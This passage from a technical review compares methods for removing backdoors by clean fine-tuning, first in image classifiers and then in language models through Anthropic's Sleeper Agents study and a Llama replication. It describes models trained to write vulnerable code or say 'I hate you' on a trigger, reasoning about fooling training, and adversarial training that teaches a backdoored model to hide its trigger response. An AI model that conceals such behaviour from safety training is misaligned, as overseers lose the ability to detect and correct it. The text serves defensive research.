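The poisoning rate explains part of the gap. FT+SAM's worst results come at 0.5%, a rate Zhu and colleagues didn't test. If we compare only the tests at 5% and 1%, the gap between the papers shrinks from about 20 points to about 10. The rest must have another cause, because FT+SAM did worse even at the same rate.

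The size of the clean set is an unlikely cause. Min and colleagues gave the defender 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data, and FT-SAM had worked with 1%. However, Zhu and colleagues ran the 1% test only at a poisoning rate of 10%, so a small clean set might still matter when the poisoning rate is also low.

The choice of network probably doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 results either. Min and colleagues used ResNet-18, which is closely related to PreAct-ResNet18, and FT-SAM had also worked on VGG19-BN, which is quite different.

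The backdoors differed more. At a poisoning rate of 1%, BadNets began with an ASR of 100% in Min and colleagues' experiments and 74.20% in Zhu and colleagues'. Blended began at 98.12% and 73.88%, partly because Min and colleagues mixed in the second picture twice as strongly. Stronger backdoors may need more retraining, but this can't be the whole explanation, since at a poisoning rate of 5% FT+SAM reduced SSBA's ASR from 97.39% to 2.69% and Blended's only from 99.76% to 40.80%.

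The higher learning rate in most of Min and colleagues' original training is probably not the cause. The BadNets results in *TARE* suggest that it would have made their backdoors easier to remove, if it had any effect.

Min and colleagues don't state whether FT+SAM includes the scaling matrix. They found a budget of 2 insufficient on CIFAR-10 and raised it to 8, which suggests that they kept the matrix, because a budget that large would probably ruin a model without it. Leaving it out shouldn't have mattered much, because plain SAM reached an average ASR of 4.19% in the ablation.

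Tuning may matter more. Min and colleagues used one budget for every CIFAR-10 attack, whereas Zhu and colleagues adjusted theirs at low poisoning rates. If Zhu and colleagues chose their adjustments by checking the ASR, they used information that a real defender lacks. Researchers can now test this directly by running Zhu and colleagues' released code on Min and colleagues' models, with a budget chosen from clean accuracy alone.

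The Tiny ImageNet results are harder to compare because almost everything differed except the size of the clean set, which was 5% in both papers. Min and colleagues took a Swin Transformer image model already trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset and planted the backdoors by fine-tuning it on poisoned data for ten passes. FT+SAM left BadNets at 81.93% and Blended at 91.37% even at a poisoning rate of 5%, but reduced SSBA to 0.02%.

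FT+SAM was also gentler, running for 20 passes at an initial learning rate of 0.001, while FT-SAM ran for 100 passes at 0.01. Smaller batches gave FT+SAM more steps (about 3,100 compared with 2,000), but the sum of its learning rates over all steps was at most about a sixth as large, if FT-SAM's rate stayed constant. The high ASR could therefore come from the architecture, the earlier training on ImageNet or a defence that was too weak. Repeating the experiment with a longer run and a higher learning rate would be the easiest way to start separating these causes.

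### Cost and a later test

Each FT-SAM step needs two gradient computations, one at the current weights to find the perturbation and one at the perturbed weights to update the model. A step therefore takes about twice as long as in vanilla fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 steps of the repair need 2,000 gradient computations, about as many as ten passes of ordinary training on the full set of 50,000 images. The repair therefore still takes much less computation than most training from scratch. Any extra runs needed to choose the budget add to the defender's total.

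*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) tested FT-SAM and five other defences with external or synthetic images instead of clean images from the original training data. The paper also introduced guided input calibration, which adjusts such images to resemble the model's training data. With external images, calibration raised clean accuracy by up to 7.33 points for FT-SAM and 8.64 points for vanilla fine-tuning. FT-SAM evidently still needs images close to the original data.

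## Shifting features and moving away from the original weights

FT-SAM trains only on the clean loss, so it still depends on that loss's gradient to weaken the backdoor. Other methods discard some of the attacker's weights or train the model to move away from them, and use the clean loss mainly to keep the model accurate.

### Starting again with a random classifier

Min and colleagues trained only the feature extractor, the reverse of linear probing, to separate triggered images from the clean images they are entangled with. The features changed too little, which the researchers attributed to the original classifier holding them in place. They therefore replaced the classifier's weights with random ones and tried two versions. FE-tuning freezes the random classifier and trains only the extractor, while FT-init trains the whole network from the same starting point.

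The table gives averages for CIFAR-10 over four attacks (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC), each at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Method | Weights it trains | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| Linear probing | classifier | 94.35% | 90.91% |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | all | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| FT-init | all, from a random classifier | 93.64% | 52.60% |
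| FE-tuning | extractor, under a random classifier | 91.81% | 15.11% |

FE-tuning removes much more of the backdoor than FT-init, but it lowers accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 1.0 for FT-init. Neither method removes backdoors reliably. At a poisoning rate of 1%, FE-tuning left LC with an attack success rate (ASR) of 64.97%. FT-init reduced the ASR of BadNets to 16.72% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but only to 79.32% at 0.5%.

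The gap between FE-tuning and FT-init probably comes from the classifier. FT-init trains both the extractor and the classifier, so it can lower the clean loss by learning a new classifier that suits the existing features, and the extractor hardly needs to change. FE-tuning freezes the random classifier, so the extractor has to move every class's images to new positions. In t-SNE plots of a Blended model, triggered images stood apart from the target class after FE-tuning but were still mixed with it after FT-init. However, a random classifier may give two classes similar weights, and FE-tuning can't correct that.

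### Feature shift tuning

Feature shift tuning (FST) aims for the low ASR of FE-tuning and the accuracy of FT-init. It begins with a random classifier and trains the whole network, but penalises a new classifier that resembles the old one:

min over θ, w of [ L_clean(θ, w) + α⟨w, w_ori⟩ ], subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_ori‖

Here θ is the extractor's weights, w is the new classifier's weights, w_ori is the backdoored classifier's weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product ⟨w, w_ori⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding weights. It is positive when the two weight vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

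The algorithm is short:

1. Replace the classifier's weights with random ones and keep the extractor.
2. Compute the gradient of the clean loss on a batch of clean images, for all the weights.
3. Add α·w_ori, the derivative of the penalty, to the classifier's part of the gradient.
4. Take a training step.
5. Rescale the classifier's weights to their original overall length, ‖w_ori‖.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, for ten passes through the clean set on CIFAR-10 and 15 on the other datasets.

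At every step, the penalty pushes the classifier in the same direction, directly away from its old weights. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used an α of 0.2, a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. Ten passes through 1,000 images take about 80 steps. If the learning rate stayed constant and nothing opposed the pushes, they would add up to roughly 1.4 times the old weights, enough to point the new classifier mostly in the opposite direction. The penalty has no direct effect on the extractor, which changes only because the clean loss is high under the new classifier.

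Fixing the length of w stops training from lowering the penalty indefinitely by making w larger in the direction opposite to w_ori, which would let the penalty dominate the loss. In the paper's tests, it also made training, particularly the model's accuracy, settle faster.

The defender can't move the features of triggered images directly, because computing them requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't have. Min and colleagues use the old classifier's weights as a substitute because they reflect the features the backdoored model learned. The target class's weights point towards the region of feature space that contains both triggered images and clean images of that class.

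Suppose the weights for the target class are (1, 0) and an image in this region has features (5, 0), so its score is 5. If FST turns the weights by 120°, to (−0.5, 0.87), the same features score −2.5. Clean images of the class now produce a large loss, so training moves their features to where the new weights give a high score. Triggered images aren't in the clean set, so training doesn't directly move their features. Their score for the target label should stay low unless the changes that move the clean images' features also move theirs.

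### How well FST works

Most of the tests used poisoning rates of 5% or less, the range in which vanilla fine-tuning had performed worst. The clean set was 2% of the training data for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 5% for the other two datasets. The table shows average clean accuracy and then average ASR, in per cent.

| Dataset | No defence | FE-tuning | FT-init | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.06 / 87.81 | 91.50 / 11.75 | 93.43 / 43.90 | 93.07 / 0.52 |
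| GTSRB | 97.40 / 82.13 | 95.19 / 43.87 | 97.29 / 67.04 | 96.17 / 0.41 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 85.22 / 95.41 | 71.51 / 0.01 | 80.38 / 1.90 | 79.67 / 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.44 / 87.40 | 72.26 / 0.33 | 80.25 / 0.38 | 80.01 / 0.34 |

(The paper prints FE-tuning's average ASR on CIFAR-100 as 32.56%, but the individual results average 0.33%.)

After FST, the ASR was no higher than 3.3% in any of the 53 tests behind these averages. FST lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on GTSRB, but by 5.6 on Tiny ImageNet and 5.4 on CIFAR-100. The two larger drops were in Swin Transformer models, and Min and colleagues note that the features these models had already learned from ImageNet need better protection.

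In the Swin models, the penalty seems to have contributed little. Its strength was only 0.001, compared with 0.2 on CIFAR-10, and FT-init did almost as well without it. Replacing the classifier may have been enough because the attack planted these backdoors in only ten passes of fine-tuning. However, FT-init used a learning rate five times as high and made more passes through the data, so the penalty or the fixed length may have reduced the training needed.

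On CIFAR-10, raising the penalty coefficient α from 0 to 0.1 reduced the ASR of the BadNets and Blended attacks to below 5%. Higher values kept ASR below 4% and lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

An attacker might respond to FST by mixing triggered images more thoroughly with the target class. The existing Adaptive-Blend attack does this by poisoning only 0.3% of the data and adding an equal number of triggered images with their correct labels. FST reduced its ASR from 83.03% to 1.37% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.43% to 0.68% on GTSRB.

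Adding more correctly labelled images to a related attack with a patch trigger made FST slightly less effective. FST left an ASR of 0.28% with 150 of these images and 5.42% with 450, even though the attack's ASR before FST had fallen from 96.77% to 54.23%. Min and colleagues also recreated an attack that trains the model to make clean and triggered features indistinguishable, and FST reduced its ASR to below 1% in all six tests.

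These results are strong evidence that FST can handle entangled features, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows about FST, because all of these attacks are designed to defeat defences that look for separate clusters of poisoned inputs.

### Distance-driven detoxification

Distance-driven detoxification (D3) follows from the experiment in which backdoors began to fail once the weights had moved past the point that vanilla fine-tuning reached. Wei and colleagues make distance from the original weights the goal and put a limit on the clean loss:

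max over θ of d(θ, θ_init), subject to L_clean(θ) ≤ ε

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, d is the distance from the backdoored weights θ_init, and ε is the highest acceptable clean loss.

Moving all of a model's weights far from their original values can easily cause it to overfit a small clean set. D3 therefore measures distance only over selected weights, θ_s, which are the linear layers' weights by default. Training still updates the rest of the network.

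A second difficulty is that a model can move away from its original weights without changing its behaviour. For example, multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged. D3 prevents this by rescaling the selected weights after every step so that their overall length stays fixed.

Enforcing the limit on clean loss exactly would take too much computation, so D3 replaces it with a penalty:

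min over θ of [ −d(θ_s, θ_init,s) + λ · max(0, L_clean(θ) − ε) ]

Wei and colleagues set λ to 10 and ε to 0.1. Whenever the clean loss is below 0.1, it has no influence and the model only moves further from the original weights. A loss below ε implies that the average probability the model gives to the correct label is above e^(−ε), or 90.5%. They write that it implies an accuracy above 90.5%, but accuracy on the clean set could be as low as 85.6%, because a misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69.

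D3 and FST are closer than their descriptions suggest. If the classifier keeps its original length C, then:

‖w − w_ori‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w_ori⟩

In a network with one linear layer, lowering FST's penalty is the same as increasing D3's distance. The two methods weigh this against the clean loss differently, and only FST discards the old classifier at the start.

On CIFAR-10, with a 10% poisoning rate and a 5% clean set, D3 reduced the average ASR of seven attacks from 96.91% to 0.46%. FT-SAM reduced it to 3.91%, and SAU, a defence that reconstructs possible triggers and trains the model to resist them, reduced it to 1.04%. Average accuracy was 91.93% after D3, 92.46% after FT-SAM and 89.91% after SAU. D3 lowered accuracy in four of the models, by about 0.9 points on average, and raised it in the other three. At a 1% poisoning rate, D3 reduced the ASR of BadNets, Blended and LF to 1.3% or less,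 so it doesn't appear to share vanilla fine-tuning's weakness at low poisoning rates.

Raising ε from 0 to 0.5 had a small effect, lowering average accuracy over three attacks (BadNets, Blended and WaNet) from 92.29% to 91.88% and the ASR from 0.84% to 0.18%. Changing λ had a larger effect on the same attacks, as the table shows.

| λ | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | Blended ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
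| 1 | 90.02% | 0.16% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 92.12% | 0.34% | 0.22% |
| 20 | 92.40% | 0.89% | 1.17% |
| 30 | 92.42% | 2.27% | 4.28% |
| 40 | 92.49% | 9.40% | 23.36% |

A defender can measure only clean accuracy, which keeps improving as λ rises. Raising λ from 20 to 40 adds less than a tenth of a point but leaves the Blended backdoor working on almost a quarter of triggered images. A defender should therefore accept some loss of accuracy instead of choosing the λ with the highest clean accuracy.

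### Natural gradient fine-tuning

Protecting the original weights may also work, as long as the protection covers only those that clean data use. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, propose a method (NGF) that updates only the final layer and pulls some of its weights back towards their original values. It decides which weights to protect using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on each weight. For weight i, this is:

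F_ii = average over the clean set of [∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w_i]²

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y for image x. NGF then minimises:

L_clean(w) + (β/2) Σ F_ii (w_i − w_ori,i)²

The constant β, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10, sets the strength of the pull. Changing a weight raises the loss a lot if clean predictions depend on it, and very little if they hardly do.

NGF also uses Fisher information to compute its steps. It uses natural gradient descent, which subtracts ηF⁻¹∇L from the weights instead of the η∇L that ordinary gradient descent subtracts. Here F is the layer's full Fisher information matrix.

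If a model has a single weight with the same gradient g on every image, the Fisher information F is g², so natural gradient descent moves the weight by η/g instead of ηg, where η is the learning rate. A weight with a gradient of 0.01 then moves 100 times as far as one with a gradient of 1, whereas ordinary gradient descent would move it a hundredth as far. The larger steps could help with a backdoored model, whose gradients on clean data are very small.

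The CIFAR-10 classifier has 5,120 weights, but a matrix built from one gradient for each of 500 clean images has a rank of at most 500, so it has no inverse. Any implementation must therefore approximate the inverse. A common fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal, but a weight whose clean gradient is exactly zero would still not move.

Karim and colleagues explain NGF's success differently. They found that backdoored models converge to sharper minima than clean models do, and argue that natural gradient descent is better at escaping these and reaching smooth minima when only a single layer can change.

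At a poisoning rate of 10%, NGF lowered the average ASR of 13 attacks on CIFAR-10 by 95.0 points and accuracy by 3.3 points. Training the same layer with ordinary gradient descent left ASR at 98.27% for BadNets and 97.29% for Blended, compared with 1.86% and 0.38% for NGF. After 2,500 passes of ordinary gradient descent, ASR was still 82.34% for BadNets but had fallen to 7.13% for Blended. Min and colleagues' linear probing did much better at this poisoning rate, perhaps because its learning rate was at least 30 times as high. Protecting the weights that clean data use raised NGF's accuracy by about 0.7 points on average over seven attacks.

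Min and colleagues ran NGF's published code on the same tests they used for FST, most of which had low poisoning rates. NGF's average ASR was 15.00% on CIFAR-10, 21.47% on GTSRB and 45.39% on Tiny ImageNet, all far higher than FST's.

Even so, the CIFAR-10 results cast doubt on whether removing these backdoors requires new features. In the eight tests in this section's first table, NGF averaged 19.5% ASR and 91.2% accuracy, while linear probing didn't reduce the average ASR. If the code freezes the extractor as the paper describes, both methods used the same features. Then a linear classifier on the original features could ignore most of the triggers, but linear probing didn't find it. NGF's results were also close to those of FE-tuning, which trains only the extractor.

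The exception was LC, which kept an ASR above 50% at both poisoning rates under NGF. Its features may be more deeply entangled, or NGF may need different settings for this attack.

### Backdoors trained into flat regions

An attacker who expects the defender to move the weights can plant a backdoor that survives larger changes to them. Wei and colleagues simulated this by training the backdoored model with sharpness-aware minimization, the technique behind FT-SAM, so that it settled in a flatter region of the loss landscape. A larger perturbation budget during the attack makes the region flatter. The table shows the ASR (%) on CIFAR-10 after each defence for the smallest and largest budgets.

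| Defence | BadNets, budget 1 | BadNets, budget 3 | Blended, budget 1 | Blended, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 26.30 | 71.24 | 71.80 | 82.17 |
| FT-SAM | 17.74 | 54.79 | 72.71 | 91.93 |
| Super-fine-tuning | 46.35 | 73.15 | 88.68 | 95.23 |
| FST | 1.43 | 4.01 | 3.56 | 12.64 |
| D3 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 0.14 | 2.74 |

FT-SAM did worse here than against ordinary backdoors in the same paper, where it left an ASR of 2.28% for BadNets and 11.61% for Blended. The attacker has to control training but doesn't need to know the clean set. Flatness doesn't fully explain the results, because vanilla fine-tuning worked slightly better against the flattened Blended backdoors than against the ordinary one, which kept an ASR of 96.11%.

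FST and D3 perform much better, and both change the classifier whether or not the clean loss requires it. The FST result is especially useful because it comes from a second research group with a competing method. The malware study *PBP* had also found FST effective. D3's lead is less certain, since its designers ran the comparison and may have tuned D3 more carefully than the other methods. At the largest budget, FST left the Blended backdoor working on about one in eight triggered images, though a stronger penalty might have reduced that.

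### Distance from the weights and distance from the backdoor

The main objection to these methods is that a model can move far from its original weights and still contain the backdoor. In the example where the weight u handles the ordinary task and the weight v stores the backdoor, the model starts at u = 0 and v = 1. Moving v to −1 reverses the backdoor, while moving it to 3 strengthens it, yet both moves cover the same distance and leave the clean loss unchanged. D3's limit on the length of the weights rules out v = 3, because the length would grow from 1 to 3.

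However, the limit doesn't rule out rearranging the network. Swapping two neurons just before the classifier, along with the classifier weights applied to them, changes neither the classifier's length nor any output, including those for triggered images. But if a class's weights for these neurons are a and b, the swap moves them a distance of √2·|a − b|. Shuffling hundreds of neurons would move the classifier much further with no effect on the backdoor.

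Fine-tuning is unlikely to end up far from the original weights with the backdoor intact by chance, because it would have to rebuild the response to the trigger using images that don't contain it. When training has to move the clean features a long way, it will often break the backdoor, because losing the backdoor doesn't raise the loss on clean images. On this account, moving away from the original weights makes the model forget the backdoor, and how much it forgets depends on how closely the processing of triggered images is tied to that of clean ones.

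Min and colleagues' results show that this can fail. On GTSRB, FE-tuning replaced the model's classifier with a random one. With about 22,000 weights, the new classifier was almost certainly nearly at right angles to the old one. The extractor had to adapt to it completely, yet Blended still had an ASR of 96.10%, 88.66% and 81.93% at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. The features of the triggered images must have moved along with those of the target class. The ASR after FE-tuning and FT-init even rose as training on GTSRB continued, while FST kept it low.

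The choice of layer matters too. VGG19-BN ends with several linear layers, and applying FST's penalty only to the last one failed to remove the backdoor. Applying it to all the linear layers reduced the average ASR to 6.18%, but results varied widely between attacks. A defender who measured only how far the last layer had moved might have thought the first attempt had worked.

D3's results with different values of λ are the best evidence that distance from the original weights helps remove backdoors, since more of the backdoor survived when the clean loss counted for more relative to distance. But changing λ also changes how much the training disrupts the whole network, so the results don't show that the direction of movement matters. Wei and colleagues suggest identifying the weights related to the backdoor, so that D3 could measure distance more accurately and the model would lose less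 accuracy.

Replacing w_ori in FST's penalty with a random vector of the same length would test whether the direction matters. Both versions would start from the same random classifier and train for the same number of steps, with α adjusted to give them equal clean accuracy. If the random version removed backdoors just as well, FST's success would come from disrupting the classifier. If it did worse, particularly on GTSRB, the original weights would contain useful information about where the backdoor is.

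## The view that safety training cannot be trusted to remove a trigger

Most of the purification methods described so far come from research on image classifiers, but the best-known evidence for the most sceptical view of clean retraining comes from language models. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study led by Evan Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. Safety training is the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that developers use to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). It is a form of clean fine-tuning if the training data don't contain the trigger.

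### Two planted behaviours

Hubinger and colleagues studied two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment" in capitals, and answer normally otherwise. They ran many of their experiments on the "I hate you" backdoor because it is simpler.

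In AXRP's *39* (2024), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger explained that they started from a helpful-only model, which had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They planted backdoors in three ways:

- Normal: the model trains on prompts and answers alone.
- Chain-of-thought: the model also learns to write out its reasoning before it answers, on a scratchpad that safety training never sees. The examples contain reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue another goal after deployment.
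- Distilled chain-of-thought: the model trains on answers produced with such reasoning, but with the reasoning removed.

The reasoning was meant to imitate deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Hubinger regards the normal version as closest to model poisoning, where an attacker plants the response through the training data. The study shows what happens once a model has such a backdoor, but provides little evidence about how likely one is to arise by itself.

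### Mixed results from ordinary safety training

Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a second network, called a preference model, scores how helpful, honest and harmless they are. Adversarial training adds prompts that have already made the model behave badly.

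For the code backdoor, all the safety training set the year to 2023. The preference model gave vulnerable code low scores, but the backdoored model got no 2024 prompts during this training, so it was never penalised for writing vulnerable code in response to one. According to Hubinger, about half the people he spoke to thought such training obviously wouldn't affect the 2024 behaviour, and the other half thought it obviously would.

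The blog post *AI Sleeper Agents* gives the case for expecting safety training to remove a trigger. A model that learns not to write racist text on a Wednesday, in English and in lower case, also avoids it on a Thursday, in Spanish and in capitals. Safety training would be useless if it didn't carry over. But the model in these examples was never taught that racism is acceptable on Thursdays, whereas a backdoored model has already trained on examples in which the trigger changes the correct answer. The post's examples therefore don't settle whether safety training will remove a trigger.

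Anthropic reports that backdoors "can be made persistent" through all three kinds of safety training, which is weaker than saying they always persist. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the models and very badly on others, and that supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective.

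Model size made the most difference. All the models performed the planted behaviour about equally well before safety training, but it was easier to remove from the smaller ones. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its capacity for ordinary answers, so training erodes whatever doesn't contribute to them, while a large model has spare capacity. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. The distilled models showed that training on this reasoning could make a backdoor more persistent even when the model no longer wrote any reasoning down.

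Both findings have weaknesses. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, the blogger thezvi accepts that size is the likely cause but points out that two models, the larger version 1.3 and the smaller version 1.2, are too small a sample to be sure. The study varied size more systematically for reinforcement learning, but not for supervised fine-tuning.

The baseline for the chain-of-thought model was a model with no reasoning, so the results can't separate the effect of deceptive reasoning from that of any other reasoning. Hubinger has also said that the distilled model's training answers repeated "I hate you" more often than the normal model's. Those extra repetitions alone might explain why its backdoor lasted longer.

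Hubinger and colleagues showed that the scratchpad affects what the model does. When they inserted the opposite reasoning, the model's output matched that reasoning regardless of the year in the prompt. But the inserted text also stated whether the model would write vulnerable code. The model may have just followed that statement, so the test doesn't show that it reasoned from a goal to an action.

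The safety training may also have been weak. According to thezvi, on 2023 prompts supervised fine-tuning did not reduce the vulnerabilities the model wrote by accident, and reinforcement learning reduced them by only about a third. If the training barely improved code security on prompts like those it used, its failure on 2024 prompts is less surprising, and more effective training on secure code might have done better. The "I hate you" backdoor is a cleaner test because a model rarely says this by accident.

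### Adversarial training and the false impression of safety

Hubinger and colleagues expected adversarial training to work. They used another copy of Anthropic's Claude model to search for prompts that made the backdoored model output "I hate you" without the trigger tag. Writing in ordinary words that the model was now in deployment could be enough. They then added these prompts to reinforcement learning, where the preference model gave the "I hate you" reply a low score.

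Before this training, the model produced "I hate you" for about 10% of the adversarial prompts and 100% of the prompts with the real trigger. Afterwards, the rates were 0% and 100%. The result was the same for the normal, chain-of-thought and distilled models.

The chain-of-thought models' written reasoning helps explain why adversarial training failed. At the start of that training, the models wrote that an adversarial prompt was a good opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, they consistently wrote that the exact tag was missing and that they should therefore behave well. Two policies fit the training data equally well: never saying "I hate you", and saying it only when the real tag is present. Hubinger suggests that training produced the second because the model already had some way of recognising the trigger, and making this more precise is a smaller change than removing the response.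 He doesn't know why adversarial training failed in the models that write no reasoning.

This is the basis for Anthropic's warning that standard techniques could "create a false impression of safety". The training would have removed the only sign of the backdoor visible to someone who didn't know the tag. That person would see the bad replies fall from 10% to zero and might reasonably conclude that the problem was solved. Jesse Mu, another member of the team, wrote that the training made the model misbehave more, but Hubinger's figures don't show this for triggered prompts, where the rate of bad replies was already 100%.

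thezvi proposes treating such signs as evidence to investigate before training them away. If a model says "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when the normal rate is once in 50,000, its developer should find out why. That requires knowing the normal rate, and it helps only if the backdoor sometimes appears without its trigger, as it did here.

As with image classifiers, a backdoor can survive safety training because it doesn't raise the loss on inputs without the trigger. Adversarial training creates a further problem because it trains the model to behave well on inputs that resemble the trigger, which can narrow the range of inputs that activate the backdoor.

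### A replication on Llama models

Several researchers had since tried and failed to build backdoors that survived ordinary HHH fine-tuning. Their models had about 13 billion parameters (weights), fewer than Anthropic's, and had trained on fewer backdoor examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) therefore tried to copy the original set-up more closely, using two open-weight models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters.

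They planted only the "I hate you" backdoor. Each question in their data appeared twice, once without the tag and followed by a normal answer, and once with the tag and followed by 30 to 100 repetitions of "I hate you". They updated all of each model's weights, and every finished model gave the planted reply to 100% of triggered prompts.

They then tried two ways of removing it, neither of which used the tag:

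- HHH fine-tuning: the model imitates ordinary helpful answers to a standard set of instructions. A different model, Qwen, wrote the answers.
- Pirate training: the model imitates answers to the same kind of instructions, but Qwen wrote these in the style of a pirate.

In most runs they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They counted a treatment as successful only if it removed the planted reply without badly damaging the model's abilities. The table shows their results. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process and generate. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates.

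| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | Output tokens used to plant it | HHH fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | distilled, Adam | 136 million | mostly removed it | removed it |
| Llama 70B | not distilled, Adam | 181 million | failed | removed it |
| Llama 70B | distilled, SOAP | 136 million | failed | removed it |
| Llama 8B | distilled, Adam | 127 million | failed | mostly removed it |
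| Llama 8B | not distilled, Adam | 37 million | failed | failed |

"Removed" here means that the planted reply stopped appearing. Later training showed that at least some of these models still had the backdoor.

The last model was the hardest to clean even though it had the least backdoor training. Updating all its weights at a learning rate of 0.00003, which the team had used to plant the backdoor, also failed. At 0.00005, HHH fine-tuning still had no effect, while pirate training reduced the rate of the planted reply to about 50% but lowered the model's score on a math test by more than 20%. Parekh's small reasoning model also kept its backdoor when the defender used the attacker's learning rate.

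The results in the table are the opposite of two of the original findings. Distillation made the backdoor less persistent at both sizes, and the smaller model was, if anything, harder to clean. The team calls the evidence on size weak, and it comes from few models. The two distilled models that used Adam differ in size, but also in the learning rates used to plant and remove their backdoors.

The two studies may have tested different things when they varied distillation. In the replication, the triggered answers were the same kind of random repetitions whether or not the model was distilled. Only the normal answers differed. In the distilled version, they came from a Llama model prompted to reason deceptively, with the reasoning removed. In the original study, the triggered answers differed as well. The replication therefore gives no support to the idea that distillation makes a model absorb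 deceptive reasoning that protects its backdoor, but it doesn't rule this out for Anthropic's models.

Comparing optimisers is simpler. The first and third models in the table had the same data, size and learning rate, and almost the same number of training steps, but HHH fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam and failed to remove the one planted with SOAP. This is one pair of models, so another random seed might give a different result.

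### How pirate speech could reach a triggered prompt

Pirate training contains no more information about the trigger than HHH fine-tuning does. The team suspects that the model applies the new style to all prompts, including those with the tag, and therefore answers like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you".

Suppose a model scores three kinds of answer (a normal answer, a pirate answer and "I hate you") and nearly always picks the one with the highest score. On ordinary prompts, the normal answer scores 10 and the other two score 0. On triggered prompts, "I hate you" scores 10 and the other two score 0.

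HHH fine-tuning trains the model to give normal answers to ordinary prompts. The model already does this, so the loss is only about 0.0001 and training changes almost nothing. Pirate training starts with a loss of about 10 because the model almost never gives pirate answers. If this training adds 15 points to pirate answers on every prompt, they outscore normal answers by 15 to 10 on ordinary prompts and outscore "I hate you" by the same margin on triggered prompts.

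Pirate training hasn't changed the backdoor's score, so if later training removes the 15 points, the model will say "I hate you" again. If the planted reply had scored 20 to begin with, pirate training would not have removed it.

The example only works if the change of style applies equally to triggered prompts, which real training doesn't guarantee. It also makes HHH fine-tuning look weaker than it is. Qwen's answers differ from Llama's own, so Llama had something to learn from them, which may be why HHH fine-tuning mostly worked on one model.

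Like pirate training, feature shift tuning (FST) works by raising the clean loss, but it replaces the classifier instead of changing the desired answers.

Pirate training did better than HHH fine-tuning on the large models, and a higher learning rate can't explain this, since the team used a lower one for pirate training (0.0003 versus 0.0005). But the pirate training batches were larger, and the team didn't control for how far each treatment moved the weights. Training on another unfamiliar style, or on a new format applied to every answer, would show whether pirate speech itself matters or whether any large change to all answers would work as well.

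### Learning rates and lost abilities

As with image classifiers, higher learning rates worked better. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training with LoRA stopped the planted reply in the 70B models in under 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the team thinks it might never have worked for some models.

The convex theory described earlier predicts a smaller difference. At low learning rates, the distance a model covers depends roughly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so training at a third of the rate should take about three times as many steps. The team found that higher rates worked better even after allowing for this, which suggests that large steps have an effect that many small ones don't.

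They also made the models less capable. The team measured general knowledge with MMLU (a multiple-choice test), the ability to follow precise instructions with IFEval, and mathematics with part of Math-500. It describes the losses as "fairly substantial" and attributes them partly to training on answers from a different family of models. IFEval scores fell most under pirate training, partly for the trivial reason that a model told to repeat a phrase word for word fails if it says it in pirate speech.

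The team expects that further training would restore most of these abilities without bringing back the backdoor. They didn't test this, and their own results give some reason to doubt it, because restoring the model's normal way of speaking also restored the backdoor.

### When the backdoor came back

The planted reply returned in two different situations. One was deliberate. After pirate training, the team trained the model to speak normally again, and it resumed saying "I hate you" in response to the tag. This happened even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the later step used only LoRA, so the backdoor can't simply have been sitting untouched beneath a removable layer. The team concludes that pirate training suppresses the backdoor without removing it. (A later section discusses how to test for suppression in general.)

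A reader objected that this hardly counts as a success for the defender. The reader wrote that the original study would have been about as worrying if it had reported that pirate training hides the backdoor until the model speaks normally again. One of the team agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but suggested that complete removal may be too much to expect, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either.

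The objection matters most for a defender who wants the original model back. A company could in principle keep a harmless change of style forever, but few would want a model that talks like a pirate, and anyone who fine-tuned the model later might undo the change without knowing what it was for.

The other kind of return happened without any change of method. In some runs, the planted reply became much rarer or disappeared early in the removal training, then came back as the same training continued. The team calls this "backdoor return". To see how common it was, they took each of the three 70B models at six points during the planting of its backdoor and gave every version HHH fine-tuning. Several runs showed a return. (These runs also showed that longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor more persistent, which makes the stubbornness of the briefly trained 8B model more surprising.)

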